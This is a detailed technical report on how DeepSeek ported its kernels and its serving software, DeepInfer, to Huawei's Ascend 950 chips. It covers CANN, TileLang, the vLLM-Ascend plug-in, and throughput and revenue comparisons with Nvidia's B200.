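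The 950 reduces this problem for some kernels because its vector cores can run many small threads, much as Nvidia's processors do. Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 950PR just won over Chinese customers by mimicking CUDA* quotes a Reuters report that Chinese technology companies planned to use the 950PR more than earlier Ascend chips, partly because it was more compatible with CUDA. But large matrix multiplications still run on the cube cores, so the kernels that matter most for speed still need a new design.

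### What CUDA's advantage consists of

Tuned libraries are the most obvious part of Nvidia's advantage. 雷峰网's *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！* estimates that a chip with badly written kernels may deliver only 20% of its nominal speed, and says that senior engineers often spend weeks on a single matrix multiplication. A company that uses Nvidia's cuBLAS library doesn't have to do that work itself. Nvidia also supplies debuggers and tools that show where a kernel loses time. Many engineers already know CUDA, and researchers usually publish code tested only on Nvidia's chips.

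The release of DeepSeek's V4 in April 2026 showed how much outside developers contribute. Shan and colleagues found that vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for serving models, ran V4-Pro on Nvidia's chips as soon as DeepSeek published it, but Nvidia's own serving program, TensorRT-LLM, did not. One of its kernels was written for a model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers, as the smaller V4-Flash does, but V4-Pro uses 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that reported the mismatch without changing the kernel. For more than a week, TensorRT-LLM ran V4-Pro without crashing but produced invalid text, until Shan's team found the cause and supplied a fix.

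AMD, whose chips are much closer to Nvidia's in design than Huawei's are, had a worse start. On the first day, its MI355X chip generated only one or two tokens per second for each user of V4-Pro. By day 26, AMD's engineers had raised its throughput more than a hundredfold, almost entirely by replacing PyTorch's slow general-purpose routines with optimized kernels. Part of the gain came from switching from FP8 to FP4. The hardware had not changed, so a test in the first week would have greatly underestimated the chip.

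Speed tests do not always show how good the software is. 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* compares two accelerators. The weaker one has 17.9% of the other's arithmetic speed but reached 36.9% of its measured speed, and the article credits software for the difference. But the weaker chip was only 7% slower with eight users and 64% slower with 256, as expected if memory speed limits small batches and arithmetic speed limits large ones. Memory speed could therefore explain much of the difference.

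### Complaints about CANN, and what Huawei has fixed

In September 2024, the Financial Times reported that Ascend users faced frequent crashes and errors that were hard to trace because the documentation was poor. Huawei was sending engineers to large customers to help them move their code. XPU.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910*, which cites the newspaper's reporting, says users mainly blamed the software for their dissatisfaction with the 910 and its successors.

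These problems made one another worse. CANN was mostly closed, so a customer who hit an error often couldn't read the code that caused it. It also had far fewer users than CUDA, so someone else was less likely to have hit the same error and posted a solution.

Huawei began publishing CANN's source code in August 2025 to attract developers, according to Shan and colleagues. In his keynote that September, Eric Xu promised to publish the source code of most of CANN, but only the interfaces of its compiler. *DeepSeek V4 on Huawei's Ascend 950*, a post on the programmers' site dev.to, says that CANN became fully open source in December, though "fully" may be too strong. If Huawei kept to Xu's plan, outsiders can now follow an error through the libraries but not through the compiler.

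Support for new models has improved. CANN supported V4 at launch, which it had not done for V3, and Huawei published an optimization guide and speed figures the same day. These partly address the complaint about documentation, at least for V4 users.

It is harder to tell whether CANN has become more stable. Shan and Patel called Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed" in October 2026, but Epoch AI expects immature software to keep the 950 below its specified speed. The judgements may differ because Shan and Patel studied DeepSeek's models, which engineers from Huawei and DeepSeek had worked on for months. A customer with an unusual model might still have an experience closer to the one the Financial Times described.

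### The vLLM-Ascend project

Most companies that serve open models use a program such as vLLM, which batches requests and manages the KV cache. Its developers wrote it for Nvidia's chips and later added plug-in support for other chips. The Ascend plug-in, vLLM-Ascend, began in February 2025. It supplies the parts that depend on the chip, such as attention kernels and communication, and leaves the rest of vLLM unchanged.

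The plug-in has to keep up with changes in both vLLM and CANN. vLLM's *Release Notes* (2026) list full support for V4 on the Ascend 950 in a version dated 16 June, nearly eight weeks after the model came out. Huawei had its own method for running V4 on the first day, and the plug-in may have had partial support earlier. But a company that wanted to use the 950 with standard vLLM had to wait longer than "day-one support" suggests.

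Two weeks later, according to vLLM, another version added a way to copy updated parameters, without using Nvidia's NCCL library, from the chips that train a model to those that run it. Post-training depends on this step because the model keeps writing new answers while its parameters change. Both versions were release candidates, which developers publish for testing before a final release.

### A matrix multiplication in TileLang

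Until recently, programmers who needed a new kernel had three main choices. They could write it in CUDA C++ or Ascend C, which gives full control but takes a lot of work. They could use a chipmaker's library, which is fast but hard to modify. Or they could use Triton, a simpler language from OpenAI that leaves more decisions to its compiler and has been strongest on Nvidia's chips. TileLang combines a simple syntax with more control over where data goes. A team at Peking University started building it on TVM, an open-source compiler, and DeepSeek then developed it for large-scale use.

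The example below multiplies A, a matrix with 2,048 rows and 4,096 columns, by B, which has 4,096 rows and 2,048 columns. It leaves out a few lines that declare the matrices.

```
with T.Kernel(16, 16, threads=128) as (col, row):
    A_tile = T.alloc_shared((128, 64), "float16")
    B_tile = T.alloc_shared((64, 128), "float16")
    total = T.alloc_fragment((128, 128), "float32")
    T.clear(total)
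    for k in T.Pipelined(64, num_stages=3):
        T.copy(A[row * 128, k * 64], A_tile)
        T.copy(B[k * 64, col * 128], B_tile)
        T.gemm(A_tile, B_tile, total)
    T.copy(total, C[row * 128, col * 128])
```

The programmer divides the result, C, into a 16 × 16 grid of tiles, each 128 × 128 numbers, which the chip can compute independently. For each tile, the program reserves fast memory for a piece of A and a piece of B, and even faster memory for the running total. It then goes through A's 4,096 columns 64 at a time, copying in the next piece of A and of B and adding their product to the total. It then writes the finished tile to main memory.

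The compiler works out how 128 threads should share each copy, arranges the data so that they don't slow each other down, and makes sure that no thread uses a piece before the copy is complete. `Pipelined` makes it load later pieces while the chip multiplies the current ones, with room for three sets at a time. The `gemm` line becomes a tensor-core instruction on an Nvidia chip and a cube-core operation on an Ascend. 雷峰网 puts the whole kernel at just over 30 lines, compared with more than 500 in conventional CUDA.

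The programmer still has to choose the tile size, and the best choice depends on the chip. With 256 by 256 tiles, the chip would read the matrices only half as often. But the running total for such a tile takes up 256 kilobytes, which is all the register memory in one of an H100's processors and leaves no room for anything else. On an Ascend, the total goes into the L0C buffer, which has a different size.

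The number of cores matters too. An Ascend 950PR with 32 cube cores finishes the 256 tiles in eight rounds. The grade with 28 cores needs ten, and the last round has only four tiles. It therefore takes a quarter longer, although it has only an eighth fewer cores. A small search program can try many tile sizes and keep the fastest, but someone has to run it on every kind of chip.

Some kernels, such as attention, also need more than new numbers because they have to pass results back and forth between an Ascend's cube and vector cores. *TileLang-Ascend*, an adaptation of the language for Huawei's chips, has an expert mode for such cases, in which programmers assign data to particular buffers themselves. Nvidia chips have no L0C buffer, so a kernel that names it can't run on them.

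### The first step, V3.2-Exp in 2025

DeepSeek first coordinated a release with Huawei's software developers on 29 September 2025, when it published the experimental model V3.2-Exp. The model used a new form of attention that reads only selected parts of the KV cache, and no existing library had a kernel for it. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek’s new AI model debuts with support for China-native chips and CANN* (2025) reports that Huawei's CANN team immediately published instructions for running the model and that the vLLM-Ascend developers explained how to install the extra kernels by hand. Cambricon and Hygon also announced support.

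DeepSeek published its new kernels in both TileLang and CUDA and recommended the TileLang versions for research prototypes. The TileLang code was shorter and easier to read, so engineers at other chipmakers could see what each operation had to do before writing their own versions. At this point, DeepSeek used TileLang mainly to describe the kernels clearly and still relied on CUDA for the fastest code.

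TileLang-Ascend became public on the same day, according to SourcePulse's *tilelang-ascend*. Its developers tested it on the two Ascend generations before the 950. tile-ai's *TileLang-Ascend* describes it as a specialized variant of TileLang, so programmers at first had one project for Nvidia's chips and another for Huawei's. The developers added kernels for V4 on 24 April 2026, the day the model came out.

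### The release of 30 September 2026

A year after V3.2-Exp, DeepSeek published Ascend support for TileLang and five libraries. 龙 quotes much of the announcement in *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*. DeepSeek said that most of the kernels used to train the V4 models were now written in TileLang, and that each of its TileLang training kernels had a high-performance counterpart on Ascend. It also said that the libraries came close to the hardware's limits in a number of important tests. The announcement gave no comparison with Nvidia's chips.

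**TileLang.** The main TileLang project now officially supports the Ascend 950, alongside chips from Nvidia, AMD and Apple. According to 雷峰网, the developers had already separated the code that produces instructions for a particular chip from the code that loads and starts a kernel. To add the 950, they had to write only the first part, which translates TileLang's operations into Ascend C. TileLang's features are still most complete on Nvidia's chips. The speed tests that 雷峰网 cites, in which TileLang beats Triton and matches cuBLAS, were run on an Nvidia H100, so they are little evidence of how good the new Ascend compiler is.

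**DeepGEMM** multiplies matrices, including the many small ones in a mixture-of-experts layer. The Nvidia version requires one of two recent generations of Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek's *DeepGEMM* gives its top speed on an H800 as 1,550 trillion operations per second, or 78% of that chip's FP8 maximum. DeepSeek's announcement gave no figure for the Ascend version. A 950PR with 32 cube cores can perform about 866 trillion FP8 operations per second on those cores, so even a perfect kernel would reach only 56% of the H800's result. Shan and Patel link to a separate project for the Ascend version, so DeepSeek apparently keeps the two codebases separate.

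**DeepEP** handles the all-to-all exchanges that mixture-of-experts models need. It has special kernels for Nvidia systems that forward data from the fast links inside a server to the slower network outside it. In an Atlas 950, UnifiedBus carries both kinds of traffic, but data between distant cabinets has to share narrower connections. The Ascend version, which is also a separate project, therefore has to plan its traffic differently.

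At least two other programs already did this job on Ascend. In 2024, Huawei had introduced kernels that combine communication with computation, and it used them for V4. SGLang's developers had made their own *DeepEP-Ascend*, which has a mode for small batches that takes less than 150 microseconds per exchange. At that speed, a model like V3, which needs 116 exchanges per token, could spend up to 17 milliseconds per token on communication. DeepSeek's service on Ascend takes about 7 milliseconds per token in total. It runs a different model, but it must have needed faster exchanges or a way to do other work during most of the communication.

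**FlashMLA** computes attention and is the only one of the five libraries for which DeepSeek has published detailed speeds on the 950. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek×昇腾950适配再提升* (2026) gives the speeds at release and after an update in November. The last column shows the speeds DeepSeek reported in 2025 for its V3.2 attention kernels on an Nvidia H800.

| Phase | Ascend 950, September 2026 | Ascend 950, November 2026 | Share of the chip's limit, November | Nvidia H800, 2025 |
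|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 410 TFLOPS | 425 TFLOPS | 98.5% | 640 TFLOPS |
| Decode | 360 TFLOPS | 372 TFLOPS | 86.1% | 410 TFLOPS |

The percentages imply a limit of about 432 TFLOPS (trillion operations per second), almost exactly what 32 cube cores can do in 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek therefore probably tested a chip with 32 working cube cores, and the kernel does not benefit from the 950's higher speed in FP8. During decode, the chip reads a KV cache stored in FP8 or FP4 and must convert the numbers to 16 bits before multiplying them. Eastmoney (东方财富网) suggests that this conversion can't always keep up with the cube cores.

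The H800 is about 50% faster in prefill but only about 10% faster in decode. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and DeepSeek may have improved its Nvidia kernels since. But it shows that the Ascend kernels use a much larger share of their chip's capacity than the H800 kernels, which reach 640 TFLOPS, or about 65% of that chip's 16-bit maximum. DeepSeek and Huawei have little left to gain in prefill from better kernels, so any large improvement will require a faster chip or arithmetic with fewer bits.

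The November update also added a kernel that combines attention with the smaller steps before and after it, such as rescaling the numbers and encoding each token's position. The chip can then keep intermediate results in its own buffers instead of writing them to memory between steps.

**TileKernels** is a library of dozens of smaller kernels, for example for choosing experts and for converting numbers to FP8 or FP4. In its documentation, *TileKernels*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain that developers can use the same Python commands on Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, and that the library selects the right version when the program runs. They say most of the kernels run close to the limits of the hardware. They include tests that measure each kernel's speed and compare its results with those of a plain PyTorch version, so anyone with an Ascend 950 can check the claim.

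The library needs a recent version of CANN, though, and doesn't support older Ascend chips. These include the 910C, which is in all of the more than 1,000 older supernodes Huawei has deployed. Owners of those systems have to use other kernels, such as those from TileLang-Ascend.

DeepSeek describes **DeepSelect** only as a library for selecting data efficiently. It probably serves mainly to find the highest scores in a very long list, which is how DeepSeek's models choose the stored tokens they attend to. 雷峰网 reported that on Nvidia's chips, a TileLang kernel for this step in V3.2 was two to twenty times as fast as PyTorch's standard routine. DeepSeek gave no speed for the Ascend version.

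In early December, DeepSeek also released DeepInfer, its serving program, as TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports. Outsiders can now read all the code between a user's request and CANN.

### Does one kernel run on every chip?

Leiphone (雷峰网) promotes TileLang with the line that one set of code can run on all chips. DeepSeek's own libraries are less uniform. TileKernels describes Ascend support as a "second backend", and DeepGEMM and DeepEP have separate projects for Huawei's chips. The Nvidia and Huawei platforms share the language, the commands that model developers use and the tests, but below that level DeepSeek appears to have written much of the Ascend code separately.

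Sharing this much still saves a lot of work. An engineer who knows TileLang can write for either chip without first learning CUDA C++ or Ascend C, and model code that calls TileKernels doesn't have to change. Other chipmakers also benefit. Moore Threads announced on V4's release day that its version of TileLang supported the new TileKernels, according to GMT8Press' *Moore Thread TileLang-MUSA Day-0 supports DeepSeek-V4 all new TileKernels* (2026). MetaX has a version of Wang and colleagues' library for its chips. In *Quickly Developing Powerful Flash Attention Using TileLang on AMD Instinct MI300X GPU* (2026), Huang and Wang of AMD recommend the language to programmers who don't know the company's low-level tools in depth. Each new user gives the others a reason to keep TileLang working on more than one maker's chips.

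AI models that write kernels could reduce the work further. The task suits them because a program can check a kernel's output against a known result and measure its speed, and the model can try again as often as necessary. A lack of examples used to hold them back. *MultiKernelBench* (2025) tested seven language models on kernels for Nvidia's, Huawei's and Google's chips, and found that they did much worse on platforms they had seen less of in training. Models have improved greatly since then, and they have much more code to learn from now that CANN and DeepSeek's Ascend kernels are public.

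However, the work never ends, because model designs keep changing. V4 needed new kernels even on Nvidia's chips. LMSYS (2026), the organization behind SGLang, lists new code for compressing the KV cache, selecting tokens and several other steps. Developers for every chip platform have to repeat this work for each new design, and the platform with the most developers is usually ready first.

A small project called *ds4 ascend* gives an idea of what the work involves without Huawei's help. Its developer moved V4 Flash to a pair of Ascend devices, with half of the 256 experts on each, and had to write kernels for attention, expert layers and several other parts. One bug made a kernel read a table after the program had deleted it. To catch missing kernels, the developer added a setting that stops the program whenever it would otherwise switch to the CPU without warning. The developer worked only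 on getting correct answers and left speed for later.

Moving training code is riskier. According to 雷峰网, DeepSeek has to replace every call to Nvidia's cuBLAS and NCCL libraries, and NCCL differs from Huawei's HCCL in its commands, performance and handling of failures. A small mistake in how chips exchange corrections to the parameters could ruin weeks of training without causing a crash. Even correct kernels can give slightly different results on different chips, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. DeepSeek avoids this problem within one platform by writing kernels that always add in the same order, according to Shan and colleagues.

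That habit also makes DeepSeek an unusual customer. It already wrote its own kernels for Nvidia's chips and revised them for each new generation, so adding Ascend meant more of the same kind of work. Most companies don't write kernels, so CUDA's hold on them has weakened mainly where someone else has written kernels for other chips, as DeepSeek and Huawei have for V4. A laboratory trying a new kind of model will usually still find it easier to start on Nvidia's chips.

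If the present kernels need only new tile sizes for the Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, most of the work done for the 950 will carry over. But Huawei changed the paths between the cube and vector cores for the 950. If it makes similar changes for the 960DT, programmers will have to redesign the attention kernels they have just brought close to the performance limit.

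## How DeepSeek serves its models on Ascend, and how fast

DeepSeek has run part of its public service on Huawei's chips since 24 April 2026, the day it released V4, according to Shan and colleagues. In December it published the service's code and live speed for a newer model, V4.1 Flash. By DeepSeek's figures, an Ascend 950DT earns about 37% as much per hour as a rival card, very probably Nvidia's B200.

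### How V4 cuts the work of decode

V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, has 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek stores the experts in FP4 and the attention layers in FP8. Even if every parameter took four bits, the model would fill 800 GB, so storing the weights alone requires at least six 950DTs with 144 GB each. Users' KV caches need additional memory.

In ordinary attention, the chip reads a stored key and value for every earlier token each time it produces a new token. V4 stores far fewer entries because it merges tokens. Some layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry, a method DeepSeek calls Heavily Compressed Attention. Others merge only every four, and a small component called the lightning indexer picks the entries that seem relevant. The model alternates between the two kinds of layer, and keeps the most recent tokens uncompressed so that it doesn't lose detail in the text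 it is working on.

The average input in DeepSeek's service is 98,400 tokens. At that length, a layer with heavy compression holds about 770 compressed entries, and a layer of the other kind holds about 24,600. SGLang's list of planned V4 kernels suggests that the indexer selects 1,024 of the 24,600, so attention reads about 4% of them. The indexer still scores them all, but it uses a smaller FP4 copy.

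This design lets an Ascend chip serve more users from the same memory, but it doesn't necessarily narrow the performance gap with Nvidia's chips. A 950DT has half the memory bandwidth of a B200 but less than a quarter of its FP8 speed, so it compares best when memory bandwidth is the bottleneck. A smaller cache makes decode depend less on memory and more on arithmetic, where the B200's lead is larger.

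The way V4 handles experts suits Ascend better. In a simple program, the chips send tokens to their experts, wait, compute, wait again and send the results back. DeepSeek's MegaMoE kernel splits the experts into groups and processes each separately, so one group's data can travel while another group computes. DeepSeek's technical report gives a theoretical speed-up of 1.92 times for V4-Flash, close to the maximum of two, which is possible only if communication and computation take equally long. A model with this much communication needs fast links, which are a strength of the 950DT.

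The same design makes serving software harder to write. Each layer's cache has its own compression rate, and the indexer keeps a separate cache. Shan and colleagues write that vLLM's developers had to choose memory blocks that fit both rates and sort the pages by size to keep the chip's memory from filling up with unusable gaps.

### SemiAnalysis's tests from launch to day 43

Shan's team tested V4-Pro repeatedly between its release and 6 June. Their project, InferenceX, runs the public versions of serving programs with the settings that chipmakers and developers recommend. It varies the number of simultaneous users and records both the total output per chip and the speed for each user. Both figures are needed to describe a system's performance because larger batches raise total output but slow down each user.

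The results show how much software changed the speed of the same hardware within six weeks.

| System | At or soon after launch | By early June |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 with vLLM | About 300,000 tokens per second per megawatt, at 50 per user | Nearly 500,000 |
| Nvidia B300 with SGLang | Worked without major problems | Three times as fast, after a gain made in less than a week |
| Nvidia GB300 rack with SGLang | SemiAnalysis's own system was down; CoreWeave lent two racks | The best of all systems tested with SGLang |
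| AMD MI355X with SGLang | One or two tokens per second per user | More than 100 times the throughput by day 26 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Worked, with Huawei's own guide and figures | No speed from SemiAnalysis |

The team calculated a cost of $0.156 per million output tokens for the GB300 at 50 tokens per second per user, with inputs of about 8,000 tokens and outputs of about 1,000. The rack's 72 chips can exchange expert data over fast links, while traffic between B200 or B300 servers, which have eight chips each, has to use a slower network. SGLang's developers also doubled the number of GB300 chips that share the experts during decode, from eight to 16.

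Another gain came from speculative decoding, which SGLang supported for V4 on the third day. A small extra part of the model guesses the next few tokens, and the full model checks all the guesses in one pass. If the first two guesses are right, the user gets three tokens for one reading of the parameters, because the full model also supplies the token that follows. Checking requires extra arithmetic, so the method helps most with small batches, when the multipliers would otherwise be idle until data arrived from memory. With very large batches, it can reduce total output.

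How often the guesses are right depends on the text, so published speeds are hard to transfer from one service to another. Huawei's engineers therefore reported the time per pass. Customers can calculate their own speed from this time and the average number of tokens per pass on their own traffic. Shan and colleagues call the method "very elegant", and it is less misleading than reporting a speed based on unusually predictable text.

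The SemiAnalysis study's only data on Huawei is a recording of three decode steps of V4-Flash on 16 chips. It shows that the chips computed the shared expert, which every token passes through, while they worked on the other experts, so it added no time. They could also compress the KV cache during other work without adding time. This is good evidence that Huawei had optimized the model before its release, since a hasty conversion would normally run such steps one after another. But a recording of three steps is little help in estimating how many users a 950DT can serve. In June, Shan's team said that they had speed figures for Huawei and planned to compare its chips with the H200 and B200 on the same test.

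### A request's path through DeepInfer

A request to DeepInfer, DeepSeek's serving program, first reaches a component called deepseek-recipe, which turns the customer's messages into tokens in the format the model expects. DeepSeek published deepseek-recipe so that other companies' services would process requests the same way its own does.

The service then looks for stored results from earlier requests that began with the same text. DeepSeek keeps these in a cache spread across many machines, so a request can reuse them even if it goes to a different machine from the previous one. According to 钛媒体, DeepSeek keeps most of this cache for three to seven days. It keeps the uncompressed entries for recent tokens for only about 180 seconds. The service still finds them more than 98% of the time, evidently because most requests in a long automated task follow one another within three minutes.

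When those recent entries have expired, the service can rebuild them by reprocessing a limited stretch at the end of the stored text, which takes a little computation but saves a lot of storage. This seems to be what DeepSeek means by "bounded replay", a feature listed in 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源推理框架DeepInfer，兼容英伟达与昇腾，为V4.1 Flash提供高吞吐低延迟服务* (2026).

The remaining text goes to prefill. DeepInfer can split a long input among several cards, but if the pieces were equal in length, the cards with later pieces would have more work, because later tokens have more earlier text to attend to. The repository's feature list, which 崔 also cites, includes a "balanced" split to avoid this. DeepSeek's deployment guide recommends spreading the experts over just two to eight cards during prefill. Each expert already gets a large batch at this stage, so adding cards would mainly add communication.

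DeepSeek's test set-up for decode spreads the experts over 64 cards. V4.1 Flash has 384 experts to choose from, so each card holds six, plus probably a copy of a shared expert that every token uses. For attention, each card handles a separate group of users and keeps their KV caches, so the cards exchange data for the experts but not for attention. In DeepSeek's tests, 64 cards produced more output per card than eight at every batch size. But DeepSeek warns in its guide that once memory is no longer the bottleneck, adding more cards only increases communication and waiting.

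After each pass, the program picks the next tokens, checks them against any required format, such as JSON, and sends them to the customer. The server's ordinary processor also has to prepare the next batch, which includes removing users whose answers are complete and adding new ones. In an older design, the accelerator sits idle during this work. If a pass took 20 milliseconds and the preparation three, the accelerator would be idle 13% of the time. DeepInfer prepares the next batch while the current one is running.

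Speculative decoding also allows each pass to take longer than DeepSeek's 7 milliseconds per token, because one pass can produce several tokens. In DeepSeek's tests, the model predicts three tokens at a time and 75% of the predictions are right. A pass then yields between 2.7 and 3.25 tokens, depending on how DeepSeek calculates the 75%. If the live service has similar settings, each pass takes 20 to 24 milliseconds. Communication through the kernels in SGLang's *DeepEP-Ascend* could take up to 17 milliseconds of that. This would fit only if the cards could do much of their other work during the exchanges.

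### What DeepSeek published and what it kept

DeepSeek released DeepInfer in two steps. The first version, released on 20 October 2026, ran on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026) lists distributed inference, speculative decoding and structured output among the framework's features, and V4.1 Flash as the only model that version supported.

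On 1 December (2 December according to 崔's article), DeepSeek released the Ascend code from its live service, with better kernels, communication, memory management and scheduling. The Apache 2.0 licence lets other companies change the code and sell services based on it. 财新网 reports that Chinese companies can now use it to offer DeepSeek's models on their own Ascend cards at the same quality.

That is true only of part of the service. Zhong Xinlong of the CCID research institute told 崔 that DeepSeek had not yet published three things a complete online service needs:

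- the distributed KV cache, which lets one machine reuse another's results
- the software that coordinates the cards for prefill with those for decode
- the load balancing that divides requests among copies of the model

Chu notes that the published version provides offline inference, meaning it processes inputs an operator gives it directly. To serve the public, a company has to build the missing parts or adapt them from a program such as vLLM. The published kernels are also slightly slower than the ones DeepSeek uses itself, because DeepSeek left some hand-written machine code out of the attention library. DeepSeek says this slows the decode kernel by 5% to 10% and the service as a whole by no more than 5%.

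The cache is the most valuable part missing from the published code. With DeepSeek's cache, a prefill card handles 929,600 input tokens per second, instead of the 26,030 it would handle without any reuse, because it has to compute only one token in 36. A newcomer with the published code but no good cache would need many more cards to serve the same customers.

### The live figures for V4.1 Flash

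DeepSeek collected its figures between 16:00 and 18:00 on 1 December, on machines with 128 Ascend 950DT chips. It reported a median wait of 277 milliseconds for the first token, with 90% of requests waiting no more than 459 milliseconds. A single card at its full-load rate would need about 106 milliseconds to process the 2,750 new tokens in an average request, so most of the median wait probably goes to queueing, fetching the cache and the first decode pass.

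Users then received 137.9 tokens per second. That is many times faster than anyone can read, but programs working through long tasks benefit from the speed. DeepSeek ranked the service's delay and economy in the top tier worldwide. Its figures support the claim about delay fairly well, at least for requests that are almost entirely in the cache.

DeepSeek hasn't said what share of its traffic runs on Ascend. 钛媒体 puts DeepSeek's total at 155 trillion tokens a day. If all of those tokens were input to V4.1 Flash with the same cache rate, about 2,400 chips at 80% load, or 19 of the 128-chip machines, could do the prefill. Decode would need more chips, but even a very large service may not need tens of thousands of them.

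DeepSeek published the following comparison with a rival it did not name. The speeds are for a card at full load.

| Measure, per card | Ascend 950DT | Rival | Ascend's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill of new text, tokens per second | 26,030 | 77,740 | 33% |
| Decode, tokens per second | 7,409 | 17,840 | 42% |
| Revenue per hour at 80% load, yuan | 117.9 | 318.1 | 37% |

DeepSeek calculated the revenue figure in 财新网's headline by assuming a load of 80% and applying its off-peak prices, although the two hours fell in its peak period, when prices are twice as high. At peak prices the same work would bring in about 236 yuan. Using off-peak prices makes the absolute figure conservative but doesn't affect the comparison, because doubling every price would double the rival's revenue too.

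Most input tokens come from the cache, and DeepSeek charges 0.02 yuan per million for these, compared with 1 yuan per million for new text. In an hour at full load, a prefill card handles 93.7 million new tokens, worth 93.7 yuan, and about 3.25 billion cached ones, worth 65 yuan. At 80% load, it would earn 127 yuan an hour. The published average of 117.9 yuan also includes decode cards, so if these are the off-peak prices, a decode card must earn somewhat less than a prefill card.

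The same prices show how strongly revenue depends on the customers. The table assumes that fetching cached results takes none of the accelerator's time.

| Share of input found in the cache | Revenue of an Ascend prefill card at 80% load |
|---|---|
| 0% | 75 yuan per hour |
| 90% | 88 yuan per hour |
| 97.2% | 127 yuan per hour |
| 99% | 223 yuan per hour |

The 118 yuan figure applies to DeepSeek's traffic during two hours of one afternoon, not to the chip in general. Another company could run the same model on the same chips and earn a third less because its customers send more varied text.

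### Who the rival is, and why the gap is smaller than the specifications suggest

Of Nvidia's chips, DeepInfer supports only the generation that includes the B200 and the GB200, which pairs B200 chips with Nvidia's own processors. 钛媒体 identifies the rival as the B200, for which DeepSeek has published separate test charts. On one of those charts, the B200 produces about 17,900 tokens per second with 64 users per card, almost exactly the rival's figure for decode. The match could be a coincidence, but no other candidate fits as well.

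On paper, the B200 should be further ahead, since it performs 4,500 trillion FP8 operations per second. 钛媒体 gives 804 trillion for the Ascend chip, or 17.9% as many, but that figure is for a version with 28 cube cores. The best 950DT has 36 and reaches about 23% of the B200's speed. DeepSeek hasn't said which version it uses.

The decode result is easier to explain, because the 950DT has half the B200's memory bandwidth. A job limited partly by memory and partly by arithmetic should run at between 23% and 50% of the B200's speed, and decode runs at 42%.

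Ascend may do relatively well in prefill, reaching 33%, because DeepSeek's software leaves much of the B200's arithmetic speed unused. Memory can't explain the result, since prefill depends mainly on arithmetic. DeepSeek's documentation gives the B200 1,350 TFLOPS for attention in prefill, about 60% of what the chip can do in 16-bit arithmetic. The Ascend attention kernel reaches 31% of the B200's result and already runs at 98.5% of its own chip's limit. This explanation assumes that the other kernels behave similarly.

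If this reading is right, the B200 has a good deal of unused capacity, and DeepSeek or Nvidia could widen the gap with Huawei again without new hardware.

### Does the gap depend on the number of users?

The 中财网 market notice *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) highlights a much better result for Ascend. With few users, a single stream ran at 332 tokens per second, 94% of the rival chip's speed. 钛媒体 estimated the values from DeepSeek's charts by eye and found the same pattern. Both chips ran the model under the same settings, with experts spread over 64 cards and inputs of about 130,000 tokens.

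| Users per card | Ascend, tokens per second | B200, tokens per second | Ascend's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 16 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 84% |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 38% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

钛媒体 concludes that no one can say how far Ascend trails without specifying the number of users. It adds that the 93% figure is irrelevant in practice, since no large service could afford to give each card only eight users. It places DeepSeek's live service near the 64-user row. The live figures suggest slightly fewer, since 7,409 tokens per second per card divided by 137.9 per stream is about 54 streams.

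But comparing the chips at the same number of users understates the B200's advantage, because its users get faster answers. With 64 users, each gets about 131 tokens per second on Ascend and 280 on the B200. An operator who considered 131 fast enough would put more users on the B200. Interpolating between the rows gives an estimate of how much the B200 would then produce.

| Speed for each user | Ascend, tokens per second | B200 at the same speed per user | Ascend's share |
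|---|---|---|---|
| 338 | 2,700 (8 users) | about 7,600 (22 users) | 36% |
| 294 | 4,700 (16 users) | about 14,600 (50 users) | 32% |
| 213 | 6,800 (32 users) | about 21,200 (100 users) | 32% |
| 131 | 8,400 (64 users) | about 25,900 (197 users) | 32% |

The numbers are rough, especially in the top row, where a small misreading of the chart would change the result a lot. But if both services promise their users the same speed, almost all of the variation disappears, and an Ascend card does about a third of the work of a B200 whether that speed is high or moderate. The 93% figure reflects only that eight users are too few to keep a B200 busy.

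The prefill charts are consistent with this. As DeepSeek raised the number of tokens per card from 8,192 to 32,768, Ascend's speed rose from 29,900 to 31,900 tokens per second and the B200's from 79,500 to 87,500, so Ascend stayed at about 37% of the B200's speed. In the live service the figure is 33%, partly because the Ascend cards fell further below their test results than the B200s did.

### What an Ascend card-hour may cost

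The Ascend card earns 117.9 yuan an hour, 37% of the rival's 318.1. To match the rival's revenue per yuan spent, it can therefore cost at most 37% as much per hour. If the rival costs 60 yuan an hour, including its share of the building, power and staff, the Ascend card can cost no more than about 22 yuan.

At those costs, both cards have a profit margin of 81%, but the rival earns a profit of 258 yuan an hour and the Ascend card earns 96. A company limited by money rather than chip supply can treat them as equal, while one with space or electricity for only a fixed number of cards would still prefer the rival.

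DeepSeek has published no costs. The available prices put Ascend on both sides of the 37% line.

| Basis | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia | Ascend's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's assumed prices | $20,000 | $40,000 (B300) | 50% |
| DeepSeek's reported order, against the same Nvidia price | $16,000 | $40,000 (B300) | 40% |
| Monthly rent of a machine | 90,000 yuan | 335,000 yuan (B200) | 27% |

Ascend would earn less per dollar than Nvidia's chip based on purchase prices, though the B300 is somewhat newer and more expensive than the B200. Ascend would earn more based on rents, but these come from 中财网, which doesn't give the number of cards in each machine. B200 servers usually have eight. If this one does, the Ascend machine would need at least six cards to be the better deal. The notice also mistakes the 117.9 yuan of revenue for a cost, so its other numbers may be unreliable too.

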